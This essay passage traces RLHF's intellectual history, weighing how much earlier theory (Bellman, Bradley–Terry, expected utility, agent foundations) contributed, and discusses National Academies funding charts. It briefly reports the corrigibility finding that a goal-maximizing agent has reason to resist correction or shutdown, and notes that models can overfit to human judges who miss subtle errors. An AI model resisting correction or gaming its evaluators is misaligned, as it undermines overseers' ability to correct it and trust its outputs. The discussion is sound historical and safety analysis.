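| 1988 | Richard Sutton, at GTE Laboratories, analyzes how a program can improve its forecast of future reward after every step instead of waiting for the end. | Too old | Non-mission |
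| 2000 | Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in Berkeley, publish methods for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behavior. | Not used | Not used |
| 2011 | Groups in France and Germany train programs with preferences between behaviors instead of numerical rewards. | Technology | Mission-oriented |
| 2017 | Google researchers design the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, for translation. | In the predecessor | Mission-oriented |
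| 2017 | John Schulman's group at OpenAI publishes a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change a program's behavior. | Technology | Disputed |
| 2017 | Paul Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, train simulated robots with people's choices between short video clips. | Technology | Mission-oriented |
| 2019 | Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, apply the method to a language model. | Technology | Mission-oriented |
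| 2020 | Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, use it to improve summaries. | Technology | Mission-oriented |
| 2022 | Long Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, build InstructGPT. | Technology | Development |

The 2017 robot work shows why researchers wanted such a method. It's hard to write a numerical reward for a good backflip, but easy to say which of two clips looks more like one. A simulated robot learned the backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour.

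### Two counts of the same history

Six steps count under Hindsight's rules, all of them technology, so the share of undirected research is zero. Twelve steps count under TRACES' rules. Three of these are clearly non-mission research and three more are disputed, so the share is between 25 and 50 percent. Other reasonable choices would also change the result.

| Rules | Steps counted | Share of research with no application in view |
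|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 6 | 0% |
| Hindsight with no time limit | 11 | 18% to 45% |
| TRACES | 12 | 25% to 50% |
| TRACES, plus inverse reinforcement learning | 13 | 31% to 54% |
| TRACES, plus inverse reinforcement learning, the *Port-Royal Logic* and Jeremy Bentham's idea of adding up pleasures and pains | 15 | 40% to 60% |

Comparing InstructGPT with its predecessor, GPT-3, removes only the transformer from the list of steps, because GPT-3 had no cruder form of human feedback. The time limit alone excludes the five oldest steps.

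The range of 18 to 45 percent depends on whose motives count. Isenson classified the transistor work by the laboratory's purpose. By that test, Sutton's work at a telephone company's laboratory was directed research, and so was Bellman's at RAND, which depended on the Air Force. But in his 1984 autobiography, Bellman said he had chosen the name "dynamic programming" partly to hide from the Pentagon that he was doing mathematical research. An investigator using the funder's records would have classed his work as directed, though Bellman himself might have called it undirected.

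A real Hindsight team would have found many more than six events. It would have counted separately the engineers' improvements, such as how they chose the people who judged the answers or kept the model from losing other skills during training. These would all be technology events, so the undirected share would remain zero.

### Events or codified knowledge

Most of the older steps had become codified knowledge long before 2017. A student could learn Bellman's method from the textbook that Sutton and Andrew Barto published in 1998, without reading Bellman. Sherwin and Isenson had no count to show how much such knowledge mattered, but this history is short enough to check what the engineers took from each older idea.

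In 2017, Christiano and his coauthors cited Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. By TRACES' standards the paper was a key event, because the reward model uses its formula, but it was hardly decisive. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same formula in 1929 for ranking chess players, and it is also a simple case of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that any machine learning engineer knew by 2017. The engineers needed the formula, but the 1952 paper probably made little difference to when they built the method.

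Expected-utility theory is harder to assess. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered someone choosing between gambles, and proved that if the choices meet a few conditions of consistency, one can give each outcome $x_i$ a number $u(x_i)$ so that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility:

$$U = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of each outcome. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert and colleagues write that the theorem in theory justifies designers in turning preferences into a reward function, but they doubt that people's preferences meet its conditions. People change their minds, and their choices can depend on how a screen displays the options. Engineers also combine the choices of many people, and results in economics such as Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950 show that no way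 of combining rankings can meet every reasonable standard of fairness.

RLHF would also depart from the theorem even if people's preferences were perfectly consistent. Suppose answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A model that always gives B has an average score of 1, and so does a model that gives A half the time and C half the time. The two are equally good under the training objective, apart from any penalty for moving away from the original model. The theorem would justify this only if people had said they were indifferent between the two, but they are only asked to compare single answers. The difference between two scores therefore measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other. Nearly everyone will prefer a tidy answer to the same answer full of spelling mistakes, so the difference in score is large. Few people may notice a dangerous error in medical advice, in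 which case the difference is small.

RLHF therefore borrows the practice of representing preferences with one number and maximizing its average, but not the proof that would justify it. A tracing with a single line from 1947 to 2022 would hide this distinction.

Bellman contributed less to language models than his place in the history suggests. His equation lets a planner judge a move by its immediate reward plus the value of the position it leads to, which matters in a game with rewards along the way. Engineers training language models usually score only the finished answer. They also don't discount later rewards, as planners normally do. Lambert and colleagues point out that this makes training a contextual bandit, a problem in which a program faces a situation, makes one choice and receives one reward, so there is little to plan. Sutton's idea still applies in a limited way, because Schulman's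 algorithm estimates the final score while the answer is incomplete.

In 2023 a group at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's choices using Bradley and Terry's formula, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning algorithm. This suggests that engineers could have managed without much of the theory of sequential decisions. But the method was derived by solving the problem set up in RLHF, so the group might not have thought of it without RLHF.

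Inverse reinforcement learning looks like an ancestor of RLHF but isn't one. Both try to recover a reward function from people, and Lambert and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning "highly related" to learning a reward model. They also note that papers on RLHF rarely mention it, because engineers reached a stable method by another route. Christiano and his coauthors cited the 2000 paper, so a citation count would link the two papers, but they cited it as an alternative that requires someone to demonstrate the task, which doesn't help when people can recognize a good performance but can't give one.

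### Whether chatbots needed human feedback

The theory behind RLHF deserves little credit for chatbots if companies could have built them just as well without RLHF. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised learning, in which people write good dialogues and the model learns to imitate them. Ngo disagrees, citing OpenAI's report that its judges preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

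Ngo assumes the larger model had already had supervised training, but the InstructGPT paper describes it simply as GPT-3. InstructGPT's training began with a supervised stage, so the comparison shows that supervised training and human feedback together mattered more than size, and doesn't separate the effect of human feedback. Ngo also notes the researcher Beth Barnes's suggestion that the smaller model had probably adapted too closely to the people judging it.

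Ngo's other example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to Bing in 2023, which he says had no RLHF and sometimes gave unhinged answers. This is one case, and Microsoft's system differed from ChatGPT in other ways. A better test would compare two versions of the same model that differed only in whether they were trained with human feedback. The InstructGPT paper includes such comparisons, and its judges preferred the versions with human feedback. That is fairly good evidence that the method improved the answers, though it doesn't show how much later a popular chatbot would have appeared without it.

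Both men have some stake in the answer. Christiano helped develop the method and has had to defend himself against the charge that it accelerated AI. Ngo is trying to show that safety researchers did accelerate AI, so his argument is stronger if RLHF played a larger role.

### The National Academies' charts

Computer scientists have been tracing computing industries back to earlier research since 1995, when a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published a chart of how government-funded research had led to large computing businesses. People call it the "tire tracks" diagram because its parallel lines look like tread marks. Each industry has lines for university research, industrial research and products, with arrows showing where ideas or people moved between them.

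The lines also mark when an industry reached a certain size. In the version Hill (2016) described in *The "Tire Tracks" Diagram Corrected and Humanized by National Academy Workshop Report*, personal computers passed $1 billion in yearly revenue in the mid-1980s and $10 billion in the early 2000s. Hill took the chart's main lesson to be that university and company research comes decades before a large industry.

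In 2020 another committee updated the chart. According to the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research, the new version has more than 800 data points, and its tracks lead to companies with over a trillion dollars in combined yearly revenue. The committee used AI as an example of "resurgence," in which a field that had seemed dormant becomes commercially important. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft contributed to a separate set of tracks for AI. Elizabeth Mynatt, the committee's chair, told Communications of the ACM that it had seemed shortsighted to tell only the story of how computing companies grew out of federally funded research, since so much of daily life now depends on computing.

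Like the TRACES tracings, the charts start from successes and don't show that an industry needed the research before it. They also can't settle how much credit theory deserves, because they sort research by where people did it rather than why, which makes theory hard to show. A chart of RLHF would have a university line for Bradley and Terry and another for Sutton and Barto's early work in Massachusetts, which the Air Force helped pay for. The company lines would start much later, with OpenAI and DeepMind. Such a chart could support an argument for federal funding, but it would not separate a statistician working on taste tests from a philosopher thinking about belief. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), an earlier history of government support for computing, gives theory its own chapter, whose title calls theoretical research the field's "intangible cornerstone."

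Advocates of federal funding have since applied the argument to AI. In 2023 an alliance of technology companies, universities and scientific societies held two briefings in Congress on how federal research had led to recent advances (Computing Research Association, 2023). The chair of the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, moderated the Senate briefing, so the agency had much the same interest in the conclusion as it had in 1968. An article in Fortune (2025) opposing proposed budget cuts credited generative AI to university research funded by the NSF. It also said that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, would not have been possible without decades of federal support.

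The AlphaFold claim is stronger than most of its kind. DeepMind trained the system on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and the collection had no obvious substitute. But the example supports funding shared data more than funding theory.

### The dispute over agent theory

Much of the work on agent foundations would not appear on the Academies' charts, because private donors rather than governments have paid for it. The best-known group is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Its researchers chose their subjects with little regard for current AI systems. According to Ngo, Nate Soares of MIRI said in 2015 that the institute looked for problems that nobody could solve even if the challenge were far simpler, and in 2018 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, warned against linking the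 research directly to its possible uses.

Alex Altair takes a similar view in *Agent foundations*. He argues that the work is neither typical science, where a theory has to explain observations, nor typical mathematics, where theorems needn't describe anything real. He finds it hard to see how experiments would help, because the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet.

Like Vannevar Bush's argument for basic research, this is hard to test, since supporters can always say that the theory is meant for later systems. But they have less time than Bush did. Someone who expects dangerously capable AI within ten years can't wait the twenty or thirty years that non-mission research often took in the TRACES cases.

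Supporters can also point to concepts already in use. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues published a paper on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They showed that an agent that maximizes a fixed utility function has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because once changed it would do less to achieve the original ones. Lambert and colleagues cite the paper in a discussion of the risks of representing human preferences with a utility function, so agent theory appears in the history of RLHF as a warning about it. A tracing would leave this warning out because no part of InstructGPT uses it. Hindsight and TRACES would both have missed a theory used mainly to warn engineers about what could go wrong.

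Engineers at the AI companies explained at the time why they worked differently. Anthropic's first paper, published in 2021 and quoted by Ngo, described most earlier work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) as either narrow or "rather speculative and theoretical." Anthropic's researchers thought that theorists had once had a good excuse, because there were no capable general systems to study, but that large language models had removed it.

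Ngo's account supports the claim that RLHF owed little to theory, and it carries more weight than a critic's would because he now works on agent foundations. Christiano had written several papers in that field before he joined OpenAI, so he could have carried its ideas into the new method, much as Hindsight found that knowledge moved with people. Around 2018 he, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a theoretical scheme for supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly, and they presented RLHF as a first step. Most of the later steps never happened. Ngo thinks the engineering immediately separated from the theory. The researchers added RLHF because it improved performance, and he sees little difference between their papers and what someone interested only in making AI more capable would have written.

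Ngo still sees a possible use for theory. He thinks Christiano and MIRI both assumed that a deep understanding of intelligence would matter mainly for building a safe AI from scratch. He hopes instead that people will use it to align neural networks that companies have built without it. That hope is so far unconfirmed, and a tracing could support it only by finding at least one method in use that depends on agent theory.

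Critics object more specifically that the theory describes the wrong kind of system. Much of it treats an agent's goals as separate from its beliefs about the world, so that one could in principle replace the goals and keep the beliefs. In a language model the same network holds both, and nobody has found a clean way to separate them. Defenders reply that Turing described his computing machines before anyone had built an electronic computer, and that physics must have looked hopelessly messy before Newton. Critics answer that people remember the mathematics that proved useful and forget the rest, and defenders say the same of experiments. Both replies are fair, since each side picks its examples from successes, as the NSF did with its five innovations.

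Theory in AI safety also includes more than the theory of agents. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists learning theory among the subjects of its alignment program. AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the aim as understanding how training shapes what a model does in new situations, because a model can do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere. Learning theory studies actual neural networks, so engineers could use its results much sooner than results about ideal agents. Anyone who later finds that theory contributed to safer AI would need to say which kind of theory.

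Investigators could avoid choosing only successes by following the research forward, as Project Retrosight did with medical grants. They could list the theoretical projects under way in 2026, including those that look unpromising, and check in ten or twenty years which ones engineers have used. Citations alone would probably understate the use of mathematical work, so they would also have to interview the engineers.
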